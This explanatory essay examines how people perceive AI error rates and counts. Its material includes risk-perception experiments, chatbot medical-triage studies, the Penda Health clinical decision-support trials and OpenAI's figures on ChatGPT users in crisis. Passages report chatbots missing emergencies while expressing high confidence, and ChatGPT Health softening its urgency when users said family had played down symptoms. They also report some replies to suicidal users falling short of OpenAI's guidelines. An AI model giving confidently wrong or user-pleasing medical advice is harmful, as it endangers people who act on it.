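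In one study, clinicians read about a Mr. Jones, who had spent several weeks in a psychiatric hospital. One group read that patients like him had a 20% probability of committing a violent act in the months after discharge. Another read that 20 of every 100 patients like him would commit such an act. Peters (2020) reports in *Affect and Deliberation* that 21.3% of the first group would have refused to discharge him, compared with 40.6% of the second.

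The researchers also asked clinicians to write down what came to mind. Given a 10% risk, one wrote that "very few people are violent". Given a risk of 1 out of 10, another imagined "some guy going crazy and killing people". The researchers concluded that frequencies frighten people by making them picture an actual violent patient. The abstract of the 2000 paper supports this explanation over denominator neglect, because it reports that "2 out of 10" led to much higher perceived risk than "20%", although 2 is smaller than 20.

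The effect may depend on the reader. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up survey of 226 clinical psychologists, tested both the frequency format and a vivid description of the violence. Each made only the psychologists who worked in forensic facilities more cautious. Perhaps people who meet violent patients at work can picture an attack more easily. If so, a count of wrong museum dates should alarm readers much less than an equal count of chatbot replies that encourage suicide.

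Strong feelings can also make people ignore both figures. Slovic, Peters and colleagues cite experiments by Rottenstreich and Hsee in which the appeal of an emotionally powerful outcome changed relatively little when its probability fell from 99% to 1%. One example Peters gives is a lottery for a kiss from the participant's favorite movie star. Dreaded outcomes have a similar effect. In a 1992 study, toxicologists distinguished between high and low exposures to a cancer-causing chemical, while members of the public were more likely to consider any exposure quite risky. If a company halves an already small rate of dangerous AI answers, the public may therefore be no less worried.

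### Failures to replicate ratio bias

Lefebvre, Vieider and Villeval (2009), in *The Ratio Bias Phenomenon*, argue that ratio bias is an artifact of badly designed experiments. Earlier researchers had offered very small rewards, and some had told participants to follow their gut feeling. Most had not measured how often people choose the worse option by mistake.

Their first experiment had 166 participants in Rotterdam. Only 23% chose 9 winning balls in 100 over 1 in 10, compared with 61% and 54% in Denes-Raj and Epstein's two experiments. In their second experiment, 78 students in Lyon each made 25 choices, with prizes of up to €12 for half of them and up to €120 for the rest. They picked the larger urn 7.2% of the time when its odds were worse and the smaller urn 9.6% of the time when its odds were worse, so ratio bias was no more common than random error.

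Passerini and colleagues also found that the instructions in several classic experiments encouraged the bias. In one, participants were told that, although they knew two lotteries had identical proportions of winning numbers, they might feel that a win was less likely in one of them. When the researchers removed that sentence, the share of people who treated the lotteries as equal rose from 45% to 87%.

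Another experiment varied only whether participants could answer "no preference". They were offered a bowl with 1 losing ticket in 10 and a bowl with 10 in 100, and drawing a losing ticket would cost them €8. Of those who had to pick a bowl, 81% chose the one with fewer losing tickets. When "no preference" was also an option, 10% chose that bowl.

These results weaken the case for ratio bias when people compare two options side by side, as a hospital might when it chooses between two AI products. A newspaper reader usually sees just one figure. Lefebvre and colleagues also tested this situation, by giving each person one of three formats, and found no bias. But they tested 78 people, about 26 per format, so they could have missed a small effect.

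Other experiments that showed each person only one format did find a difference, including the one in which clinicians assessed Mr. Jones. In a 1989 experiment, Miller, Turnbull and McFarland described a child who took a chocolate-chip cookie from a jar, supposedly without looking. Some participants read that the jar held 1 such cookie among 20, and others that it held 10 among 200. The first group was more suspicious that the child had peeked, although the odds of picking a chocolate-chip cookie by chance were the same.

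The number in a headline can probably shape a reader's first impression of a risk when the reader has nothing at stake and nothing to compare it with. The evidence that it distorts careful choices is much weaker.

### Insensitivity to large totals

A larger count does not always make people care more about a disaster. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) asked 162 students at the University of Oregon whether a small country should send a water-purification plane to camps for Rwandan refugees. The plane could keep about 1,500 people alive each day in any of the camps. The students decided to send it to camps of 11,000 people 93% of the time, but to camps of 250,000 only 59% of the time. These figures exclude the 17% of students who wrongly believed that the plane would save many more lives in a small camp.

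The researchers call this psychophysical numbing, after the way people perceive light and sound. For example, adding a lamp makes a bigger difference in a dark room than in a bright one. The students might have avoided large camps for practical reasons, such as the risk of riots or new infections. But in an earlier version with 54 students, only one mentioned riots and seven mentioned infection, some of them as a reason to help the *larger* camp. Of those 54 students, 44% said outright that it was better to save 4,500 lives in the smaller camp, and 14% preferred the larger one.

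A third experiment asked 165 students how many lives a new treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About 65% gave a higher number when the disease was more common. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, and their median answer was 100.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also cite a study by Summers and others on how people judge the size of wars. Perceived size grew much more slowly than the number of deaths:

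perceived size = constant × deaths^0.32

By this formula, a war with nine times as many deaths seems about twice as large. (The paper gives three times, which would require an exponent of 0.5.) If search errors followed the same formula, 57 million wrong answers an hour would seem only about twice as bad as 7 million. The exponent for war deaths may not fit search errors, but if a similar one does, correcting the headline count from 57 million to 7 million would change readers' impressions far less than it should.

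The numbing may come from experience. An article from the British Academy describes a model in which people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most deadly events kill few people, so people notice the difference between two small tolls but not between two large ones. The model also predicts that a medium-sized disaster will shock people more in a country that is not used to mass deaths. Slovic (2024) goes further in *Valuing life*, arguing that people value a single life less when it is one of many in danger.

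### When people follow the count and when they follow the proportion

*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reports that people deciding whether to give aid are highly sensitive to the proportion of victims they can help. Yamagishi's participants, by contrast, were swayed by the number of deaths. The questions participants were asked and the numbers they were shown probably both contributed to this difference.

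Yamagishi, like Bonner and Newell, asked how risky something was and gave the number of deaths from each cause. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked whether help was worthwhile and stated the benefit as a percentage. The plane would raise the share of clean-water needs met from 5% to 50% in one small camp, and from 5% to 7% in one large camp. The students had read about the 1,500 lives in the introduction, but that number stayed the same while the percentages changed from camp to camp.

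The students who had set a minimum number of lives for each treatment also ranked three treatments, this time after reading how many people each disease would kill with and without its treatment. A majority now favored the treatment that would save the most lives, even though it reduced deaths from its disease by only 7%. Some still preferred the treatment that would save half as many people but prevent 67% of the deaths from a rarer disease.

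Companies and critics can use both tendencies. A critic who wants to show that a product is dangerous will do better to cite the number of errors, while a company that wants credit for an improvement will do better to cite the proportion it has removed. Google could point out that wrong answers in Oumi's test fell by 40% between October and February, from 15% to 9% of summaries. That reduction sounds impressive however many errors remain.

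The same habit could lead a company to spend its safety budget in the wrong place. Suppose one fix cuts a small product's harmful answers from 1,100 a day to 100, while another cuts a large product's from 50,000 to 49,000. Each fix prevents 1,000 harmful answers a day. The refugee experiments suggest that many managers would prefer the first, even if the second cost less.

These findings apply to AI only by analogy, because the experiments were about deaths, beans, refugees and patients. They also don't compare reactions to a machine's mistake with reactions to the same mistake by a person. A difference between the two could affect, for instance, the safety margin people demand of driverless cars. A direct test would tell one group that a service is wrong in 0.1% of its answers, a second that it gives 1 million wrong answers a day, and a third both. Half of each group would read that an AI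 system writes the answers, and the other half that human advisers do. The researchers would then ask participants whether they would use the service and how many errors they would expect in 1,000 answers it gave them.

### Advice on presenting an error rate and an error count

Risk-communication researchers generally recommend giving absolute numbers out of a stated total. Using the same total for both versions of the cancer risk in Yamagishi's experiment gives 1,286 and 2,414 deaths per 10,000 people, so readers can see which is larger without doing any arithmetic.

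Presenting a risk in more than one format is also common advice. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, a summary of research on jurors, recommends that experts testifying about a defendant's risk of violence use several formats together with objective estimates, so that jurors do not overestimate the risk. Experiments with graphs support showing the total number of people at risk. A chart that highlights only the people harmed makes viewers more cautious than the numbers alone do, but this effect disappears when the chart also shows everyone at risk.

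A comparison can help people use a figure that would otherwise mean little to them. Peters describes an experiment in which participants chose between health plans with different prices and quality scores. With plain scores, 35% chose one of the highest-quality plans. When the researchers added the labels "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent", 53% did. Lines marking the same categories without labels had almost no effect (36%). Peters reports that such labels also made people's judgments more consistent with their stated values. But whoever sets the boundary between "fair" and "good" gains a lot of influence, and for AI products that might be the manufacturer.

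Daily counts may help people tell a big problem from a small one. In the study of wars that Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite, the exponent rose from 0.32 to 0.99 when people saw casualties as deaths per day rather than per war, so a toll nine times as high seemed almost nine times as large. However, Bonner and Newell found that daily counts make each problem look slightly less serious.

Education is a less promising remedy. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor gave clinicians instruction in judging probabilities and frequencies, but the clinicians' estimates still depended on the range of answers on the form. Clinicians judged patients less likely to be violent when the form offered finer distinctions among small probabilities.

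The evidence for the recommended formats is encouraging but indirect, because much of it measures what people chose rather than whether they understood the risk. Peters concludes that policymakers cannot present "just the facts", because every format influences choices.

Following the advice, a description of Google's summaries might read: "In a test with hard trivia questions, 9 of every 100 summaries gave a wrong answer, down from 15 of every 100 four months earlier. If all summaries had the same error rate, and 14 of every 100 searches produced a summary, people would see about 7 million wrong answers an hour." A reader would still need to know what share of people would get the same questions wrong using ordinary search results.

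## Health advice from chatbots: which errors people act on

A chatbot's wrong answer about symptoms does harm only if someone relies on it, and patients may also misread or ignore a correct answer. The error rate of the answers can therefore be far from the error rate of the decisions people make with them. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured both rates in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, and also tested people who used ordinary sources such as search engines.

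### Medical scenarios with and without a chatbot

The researchers, led from the University of Oxford, ran the experiment in 2024 with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant played the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose a course of action on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Three groups each consulted a different AI model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website.

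The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation with a user | Right course of action, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
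| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The error rate for this task was about 5% for the models alone, about 31% for the conversations and more than 65% for the users' final answers.

Part of the loss came from what users typed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out information the model needed. Two users described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and a terrible headache, all signs of bleeding around the brain. Only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o told that user to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

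The rest of the loss came after the models answered. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

The control group, whose members used the sources they would otherwise have consulted, was better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high as those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action, which matters more for a patient's safety. About 43% of participants chose correctly, and all groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Users of GPT-4o were nevertheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend AI models for medical questions.

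The participants were not ill, and a real patient can notice whether a pain is getting worse. All three models are also old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests, but they consider it unclear whether real users would benefit. When they had GPT-4o play the patients instead, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants had. Developers who test a new model only on simulated patients could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works with the public.

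### ChatGPT Health: missed emergencies and needless alarms

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 written cases. They ran each case in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex, and made the chatbot choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

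ChatGPT Health chose a level of care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports this result and, citing OpenAI, that about 40 million people a day seek health advice from the chatbot. Very few health questions describe an emergency, so multiplying the two figures would give an absurdly high count of 21 million missed emergencies a day.

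The 52% also covers only two conditions, severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The 64 responses came from four cases, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The chatbot missed no emergencies in a further 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. Pooling all six conditions lowers the rate to 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in real use, because the researchers did not choose the cases in proportion to how often they occur.

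Advice to seek too much care was more common. ChatGPT Health gave it in 83 of 128 responses (65%) to cases that patients could safely handle at home. Most of these responses recommended a scheduled appointment, one step up the scale, and none sent the patient to an emergency department. For a young man with a sore throat, the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor in 13 of 16 responses when given only his symptoms, and in none when also given a negative strep test.

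(The test also found that a banner offering crisis help appeared inconsistently for suicidal users.)

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with six newer general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not with ChatGPT Health. On the same four emergency cases, the models chose too low a triage level in 17% of responses when they saw the original wording and had to pick a letter. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words, the rate was 21% if the models still had to pick a letter and 50% if they could answer freely.

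All the misses in the free answers recommended seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many were also conditional. For possible ketoacidosis, the advice was to check glucose and ketones and go to the emergency department if the levels were high. Whether such an answer is an error depends on what the patient does next. A patient who owns a meter and uses it will know to go to the emergency department if the levels are high, but one who reads only the first line may not.

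The right answer for asthma is also disputed. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care in the cases ChatGPT Health missed. A doctor who reviewed a sample of answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought a visit within 24 to 48 hours was appropriate for the asthma patient. If asthma is excluded, ChatGPT Health missed 5 of 32 emergencies, or 16%.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test of even newer models on breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little care in 8% of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Needless alarms made up only 5% to 7% of all responses. Like the two earlier triage tests, this one had no real users.

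### How often people follow a wrong answer

Researchers have measured reliance on AI mostly with reasoning puzzles, where they can make the assistant wrong on purpose without endangering anyone. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three such experiments with 1,372 people. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, compared with having no chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors.

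Press reports differ on how often participants accepted a wrong answer. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports a rate of 80%, compared with 93% for right answers. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, which quotes Ars Technica, reports 73.2% across all three experiments.

Following the chatbot can still be sensible. If the two effects on accuracy stay the same however reliable the chatbot is, it makes people more accurate on balance whenever it is right more than 37.5% of the time. A chatbot that is right 91% of the time would raise their accuracy by about 21 percentage points:

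0.91 × 25 − 0.09 × 15 ≈ 21

This calculation weights every mistake equally. The benefit would disappear if each mistake the chatbot caused did 17 times as much harm as each one it prevented. That could happen in medicine, for instance if the chatbot saved many people a needless appointment but persuaded a few to ignore symptoms of a stroke.

Following good advice is rational, so ordinary use reveals little about whether people rely on AI too much. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) avoided this problem by making the advice usually wrong. The advice still made participants less willing to say "I don't know", even though they had a financial incentive to be accurate. This matters in health because not knowing is often a good reason for a patient to call a doctor.

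People become more skeptical when they learn that the assistant was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a series of hard questions with a chatbot that argued for the wrong answer every time. It still persuaded them on the final question 48% of the time if nobody had told them the correct answers, compared with 21% if they had seen the correct answer after each conversation.

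In another of their experiments, participants followed a chatbot 83% of the time and a human adviser 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, so the result doesn't show that people trust chatbots more than doctors. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports an older experiment that compared AI answers with doctors' answers. Its 300 participants found inaccurate AI answers about as trustworthy as doctors' answers, and many indicated that they would follow the harmful advice. They might act differently when ill.

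Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of those pages, compared with 16% of pages without a summary. The data cover searches on every topic, not only health, and people who don't click may not believe the summary. But readers hardly ever opened a summary's sources, so very few can have noticed a mismatch between the two.

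### What lets an error through and what stops it

People are more likely to act on an error if it sounds plausible. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health correctly noted a sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then discounted it partly because he could still speak in full sentences. To someone without medical training, this looks like careful reasoning. One participant in the Oxford experiment explained their decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But a chatbot's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots missed 23 emergencies and reported high confidence in their answer each time.

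The difficulty of checking an answer matters too. Anyone can look up a museum's opening year in a few seconds, but a person told that their chest pain is not urgent can check only by getting the care the chatbot called unnecessary. Someone wrongly reassured by Google's summary about liver tests would have needed a doctor to discover the error. The correction may also come weeks later, or never, which leaves patients without the feedback that made Jones and colleagues' participants more careful.

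Urgency leaves less time for a second opinion, though Shaw and Nave found that wrong AI answers lowered people's accuracy with or without time pressure. Bad advice is also easy to follow in an emergency, because a patient wrongly told they can wait until tomorrow follows the advice by doing nothing.

Things outside the conversation can stop people from acting on a chatbot's error. A pharmacist may refuse to supply a drug without a prescription, a relative may insist on calling an ambulance, or the symptoms may become too severe to ignore. Relatives can also make things worse. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation more often when the patient said that family or friends had played down the symptoms. The change was usually toward less urgent care, although nearly all the new recommendations were still medically acceptable.

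Users can catch errors themselves. One Oxford participant held back a symptom and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions. Another redirected the conversation after Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback probably also helps, but it did not eliminate the effect in Shaw and Nave's third experiment.

General distrust would be a poor remedy because it would lead people to ignore good advice as well. The Oxford participants already left out many of the relevant conditions that the models had suggested. A warning works best if it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong or where a mistake would be dangerous.

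### Errors by clinicians in Kenya

Clinicians make mistakes too, and one of the largest studies of whether AI can reduce them took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) gave about half of these clinicians a tool called AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to review the patient's record during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could then ignore it.

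The study covered 39,849 visits, according to its abstract, although the two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. Based on the published figures, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would prevent about 22,000 diagnostic errors and 29,000 treatment errors.

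OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement was only modestly better than chance.

The benefit depended on whether clinicians acted on the alerts. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the group that could not see the alerts, and the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, and errors fell more in this second period.

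*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later randomized trial of the tool by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result favored the tool but was still compatible with no effect. Clinicians with the tool did record better diagnoses and treatment plans.

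About half of the visits in the first study contained a treatment error, but treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the second. The studies took place in different months and defined their measures differently. Still, the gap suggests that most of these errors cause no serious harm within two weeks, perhaps because many patients would have recovered anyway.

In the trial, experts judged 4.2% of 1,000 red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 91.8% to be mostly or definitely safe. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts considered only 28.4% of these decisions justified. A professional who can overrule the AI may stop some dangerous advice, but at Penda the more common problem was clinicians not fully following good advice.

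Human error in health care does great harm. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among patients who had already reached the health system. That figure covers all kinds of poor care, not just misdiagnosis. At Penda alone, an error rate of 35% would mean diagnostic errors in about 138,000 visits a year.

### Comparing a clinician with a chatbot

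Penda's 35% and the models' 5% in the Oxford study come from different tasks, so they don't show that chatbots are seven times as accurate. The Oxford models received a complete written description of a common condition and needed to name only one of several acceptable diagnoses. Penda's clinicians had to find out what was wrong with real patients, including small children, in visits that typically lasted 11 minutes. Reviewers could also mark them down for missing a second condition.

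Clinicians have more chances than chatbots to correct a mistake. They can examine the patient, order a test and arrange another visit, and Penda phones its patients eight days after a visit. A chatbot user can return with new symptoms at any hour, but if they choose not to, the company may never learn that its advice was wrong. A clinic that follows up its patients will therefore find more of its own errors, and could look worse than a chatbot company that doesn't.

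The right comparison also depends on what the user would have done otherwise. If someone cancels an appointment because of a chatbot's answer, the chatbot should be compared with the doctor they would have seen. For someone who would have searched the web, the Oxford control group is a better guide. Even a mediocre chatbot could be an improvement for people who would have waited to see whether their symptoms went away. An average across all three groups could hide serious harm to people who skipped a doctor's visit.

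### From wrong answers to harmed patients

The following example starts with the reported 40 million daily users and follows only missed emergencies. Every other number is an assumption.

| Step | Share | People a day | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a health question | | 40,000,000 | OpenAI, as reported by Digital Health |
| Describe an emergency | 1 in 1,000 | 40,000 | Assumed |
| Get the wrong advice to wait | 10% | 4,000 | Assumed, close to ChatGPT-5.5's 8% for high-risk breathing problems |
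| Would have sought emergency care, but wait because of the answer | 25% | 1,000 | Assumed |
| Suffer lasting harm from the delay | 5% | 50 | Assumed |

The chatbot misses an emergency in 1 of every 10,000 health conversations. If 40 million people each have one such conversation a day, it gives 4,000 of them dangerous advice every day, of whom 1,000 act on it and 50 suffer lasting harm. The population risk is about 18,000 people harmed a year. If the same 40 million people used the chatbot every day, each would have an individual risk of about 1 in 2,200 a year.

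The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. If all four assumed shares were twice as high, 800 people a day would suffer harm instead of 50. If all four were half as high, about 3 would. Halving the share of people who act on the wrong advice would prevent as much harm as halving the chatbot's error rate. A company could therefore make its product safer without improving the model's medical knowledge, for example by having the chatbot ask about warning signs before it tells anyone to wait.

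There would be far more needless alarms. If 1% of the users without an emergency made an unnecessary appointment, doctors would have about 400,000 extra appointments a day. Each would do little harm, but together they could delay care for other patients.

The example also leaves out the people the chatbot helps. The chatbot correctly sends 36,000 people a day to emergency care. If about 3% of them would otherwise have stayed at home, and delay is equally dangerous for them, the chatbot prevents as much harm from delay as it causes. The Oxford results are consistent with this, since chatbot users and the control group chose the right course of action about equally often.

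## ChatGPT and users in crisis: 0.15% of users and more than a million people

The worked example for health advice had to assume how many users describe an emergency, but OpenAI has published an estimate for mental health crises. In October 2025, its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* gave the percentages of users and of messages that showed signs of suicidal intent, psychosis or mania, or unusually strong attachment to the chatbot. It didn't give the number of people, but readers could work that out because ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users.

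| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.03% |

One person can show several of these signs, so adding up the rows would count some people twice.

OpenAI called the mental health conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely rare", while critics cited the total number of users affected. In BBC News' *ChatGPT shares data on how many users exhibit psychosis or suicidal thoughts* (2025), Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' use of technology at the University of California, San Francisco, said that 0.07% of hundreds of millions of users "can be quite a few people". The Australian news outlet The Daily Aus put the count in its headline, *ChatGPT sees one million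 users in mental distress each week*.

Some readers, such as crisis hotline managers, need the totals for planning, even though denominator neglect may make totals sound more alarming than percentages. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to refer suicidal users to crisis services, such as the 988 hotline in the US and Samaritans in the UK. If one in ten of the 1.2 million followed that advice, those services would hear from 120,000 people a week.

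### Signs of distress and bad responses

The 0.15% and 1.2 million figures describe what users typed, so they measure exposure, not ChatGPT's errors. They would be the same even if ChatGPT had answered all of these users perfectly, and they might rise if a reputation for good answers led more people to confide in it.

The closest OpenAI came to an error rate was a score on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its new GPT-5 model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. It is tempting to multiply the remaining 9% by the number of users:

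1,200,000 × 0.09 = 108,000 people failed each week

Briefly's news summary, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, reported that ChatGPT does not direct people to crisis helplines 9% of the time. The figure is a test score, but the summary presented it as a rate in ordinary use.

But OpenAI picked the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built such tests around cases that its existing models were getting wrong, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. On the test for psychosis and mania, unwanted responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while OpenAI estimated a reduction of 65% in real conversations. The test therefore exaggerated the improvement, and it may have exaggerated the original problem too.

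The multiplication also mixes units, because the 9% is a share of test conversations and the 1.2 million is a number of users. Someone in crisis may get dozens of replies in a week. Suppose only 1% of replies to suicidal users are bad, errors occur at random, and each user gets 20 replies. About 18% of users, or 218,000 people, would then get at least one bad reply. If only 0.1% of replies were bad, about 24,000 people would. So the true figure could be well above or well below 108,000, even though the test was harder than real life.

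Not every failure on the test is dangerous. OpenAI counted responses that did "not fully comply" with its guidelines, which could include both a reply that left out a hotline and one that helped somebody plan a suicide. The 9% error rate also depends a good deal on who does the grading, because clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of them.

### What OpenAI would have to publish

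The most important missing number is the share of real conversations with suicidal users in which ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI must have some estimate of it, because the company reported that its update cut such responses by about 65% in actual use, and calculating that reduction requires a rate before and a rate after. But the same reduction could take the rate from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. If those were shares of users, 84,000 people would get a bad response each week after the update in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

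Outsiders would also need to know how many cases OpenAI misses. Its software flags conversations that suggest a user is suicidal, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms in order to miss fewer people in danger. The company does not state whether the published 0.15% corrects for false alarms or missed cases. Missed cases matter most here, because ChatGPT may also miss hints that are too subtle for the flagging software. Experts would therefore have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations as well as flagged ones.

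A useful disclosure would sort the bad responses by severity and give the number of users as well as the number of replies. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimated that a third of such conversations went badly in 2025, almost four times OpenAI's 9%. Without those details, a reader can't tell which figure is closer to the truth for ChatGPT, because the two cover different conversations and different kinds of failure.

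OpenAI could not always count even the users in distress. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that while some users were becoming delusional, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching for signs of self-harm. Human reviewers alone could never read enough conversations to count these users. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with millions of messages. But OpenAI's alignment blog describes AI judges that look for faulty responses across millions of real conversations, including faults that users apparently did not notice. A company with such a tool could measure a failure rate in real use and have clinicians check a sample of the judges' verdicts.

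Independent researchers could also do the measuring. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies on data about how people use Claude. It acknowledged that AI companies publishing their own analyses often answer their own questions rather than those of independent researchers.

### Users, messages, weeks and years

By OpenAI's figures, 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The message rate is a third of the user rate even though its definition is broader.

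Most people in distress also ask ChatGPT about other things, which lowers the share of messages that show distress. If the definitions for users and messages matched, and flagged users sent an average number of messages, a third of their messages would show suicidal thoughts or intent (0.05 ÷ 0.15). For psychosis and mania, it would be a seventh. The real shares may be lower if people in crisis write more than others, as Adam Raine did. Raine was a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents are suing OpenAI. The Daily Aus reports, from court documents, that he was spending almost four hours a day on ChatGPT before his death, and that his conversations mentioned suicide almost 1,300 times. In any one week, he would have added one to the count of users and perhaps hundreds to the count of messages.

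Counting messages gives a larger total. Assuming the average user sends 20 messages a week, users would send 16 billion messages a week, and 0.05% of them, or 8 million, would contain signs of suicidal thoughts. It would be equally accurate for a critic to cite those 8 million messages or for OpenAI to say that 99.95% of messages contain no such signs.

Converting the weekly number to a yearly one is harder. Multiplying 1.2 million by 52 gives 62 million people a year, but that is right only if nobody is in crisis in more than one week. If the same people were in crisis every week, the yearly number would still be 1.2 million. If the average person was in crisis in four weeks of the year, it would be about 16 million. OpenAI could find the yearly number by counting how many different users it flags in a year.

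The same problem affects comparisons with the general population. In a US government survey, 5.2% of adults, about 13 million people, reported serious thoughts of suicide in a year. The newsletter Platformer gives a figure of 12.6% for Americans aged 18 to 25 in 2024. ChatGPT's 0.15% is much lower than both figures, but this does not show that its users are less troubled than other people.

That conclusion would be wrong, because the survey's figure covers a year and OpenAI's covers a week. If each American who had such thoughts had them in only one week of the year, about 0.1% of adults would have them in any given week, less than the share OpenAI found. If the thoughts lasted ten weeks on average, the weekly share would be 1%, nearly seven times OpenAI's figure. The survey also asked everyone directly about suicidal thoughts, whereas OpenAI counted people who volunteered signs of a plan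 or intent to ChatGPT. And the survey covered American adults, while ChatGPT has users all over the world, including teenagers. The comparison can't show whether ChatGPT users are more or less likely to be suicidal than other people, let alone whether ChatGPT makes them suicidal.

### Sam Altman's estimate of 1,500 deaths a week

A month before the disclosure, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar calculation about deaths. He told Tucker Carlson that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week, and that if 10% of them use ChatGPT, about 1,500 a week may have talked to it and killed themselves anyway. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said (Fortune, 2025). The World Health Organization's figure of about 720,000 suicides a year would give about 1,400 a week.

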